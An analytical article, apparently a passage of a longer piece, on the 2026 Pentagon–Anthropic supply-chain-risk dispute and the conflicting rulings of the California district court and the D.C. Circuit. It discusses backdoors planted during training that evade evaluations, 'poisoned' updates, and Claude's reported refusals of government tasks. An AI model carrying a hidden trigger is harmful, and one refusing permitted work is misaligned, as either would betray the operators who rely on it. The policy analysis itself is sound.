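The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

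Anthropic replied that it had no way to do what Michael feared. It said that once it hands the model over, it cannot access, alter or shut down the copy on the department's systems or see what users ask it. The copy does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test any new model Anthropic offers before they approve it. The company also said that it had no objection to the operation in question, and the government did not dispute this.

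The government did not rebut the evidence about access, but it changed its argument. In a 17 March declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or even shut it off around a military operation. His declaration a week later discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, but said the difference was that they could not trust Anthropic.

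The revised argument is technically better than the original. A saboteur who plants a backdoor during training needs no access afterwards, so Anthropic's lack of a kill switch does not rule out latent sabotage. The tests described in court would not rule it out either. Testers gave each model prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models, so they would probably have missed a rare trigger.

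But all of this also applies to models from Anthropic's competitors. To single out one company, the government needed a reason to think it was more likely than the others to sabotage its product. An open quarrel gives a supplier some motive, and Anthropic had said that removing its limits would contradict its deeply held values. However, a company planning secret sabotage would have done better to accept the contract and stay on good terms with the customer. Anthropic instead argued about the terms for months and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

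### "An adversary" or "any person"

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this covers covert acts or hacks, not a company's public position on its contract. She noted that 2012 Pentagon instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

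The US District Court for the Northern District of California also found serious faults in the procedure. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work. The required risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to an agreement.

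Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had also denied it due process. She found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic, since Hegseth had just threatened to force the company to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The record also contained no documented concern about the supply chain before the dispute. The government could answer that a product can be both valuable and risky, and that an army worries most about suppliers it depends on, but this would not explain the lack of earlier documentation.

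On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way by two votes to one in a separate case about Hegseth's other determination, made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

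The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic had argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the law requires a bad motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Katsas disagreed because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and held that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product rather than why.

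He also believed the military danger was real. Restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract terms through training. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Lin's ruling describes one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice.

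The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin accepted that the limits were purely contractual, because the company had no technical means to stop the department from using its copy of Claude for prohibited purposes. Katsas was concerned about what Anthropic could do through training. Both can be right, since a company that cannot control the current model could still train the next one to refuse more.

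Henderson objected that Congress had passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She did not think it was meant for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
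|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Does an open restriction count? | No | Yes, if the supplier builds it into the product |
| Retaliation for criticism | Proven | Not proven |
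| Result | Strikes down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upholds Claude's exclusion from the department's systems and contract work |

Both results can stand because the courts applied different laws, but the courts disagree about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

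### Which meaning is more useful against sabotage?

The broader law has an advantage because it doesn't require proof of motive, which is hard to get. If Newag wrote the Polish train locks to win repair work, it was greedy but not obviously an "adversary", yet whatever the motive, a train that won't start is useless. An army that found a similar lock in its drones would want to exclude the supplier at once, without first having to establish the supplier's intent.

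The disadvantage of the majority's reading is that nearly every manufacturer deliberately limits what its product will do. A board that stops a drone from firing outside a permitted area is one such limit, and a future secretary who disliked it might use this reading to call the board's maker a supply chain risk. Companies may then hesitate to add safety features or to be frank about their products' weaknesses, which would be bad for an army that has to rely on its suppliers to report faults.

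Neither law treats a supplier's openness about limits as decisive, but it matters a great deal in practice because the army can test a stated limit, plan around it or buy something else. A known limit can still cause surprises. A model trained to refuse requests for autonomous killing might also refuse a harmless request that looks similar, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Katsas was right to take that possibility seriously, but an unintended refusal would be a malfunction rather than sabotage.

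Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company objected that the majority had read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which could extend the law to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion remains in force unless the court decides otherwise.

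Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must write contract terms that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* adds that agencies must also test AI systems for security and reliability. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, a rule many people see as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

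Such terms are useful against a supplier that openly withdraws its product in a crisis, because the government can show that the supplier broke its promise. They help against a hidden fault only after somebody has found it and proved who planted it. Dragon Sector began analysing the Polish trains in 2022, and no court has yet decided who wrote the locks.
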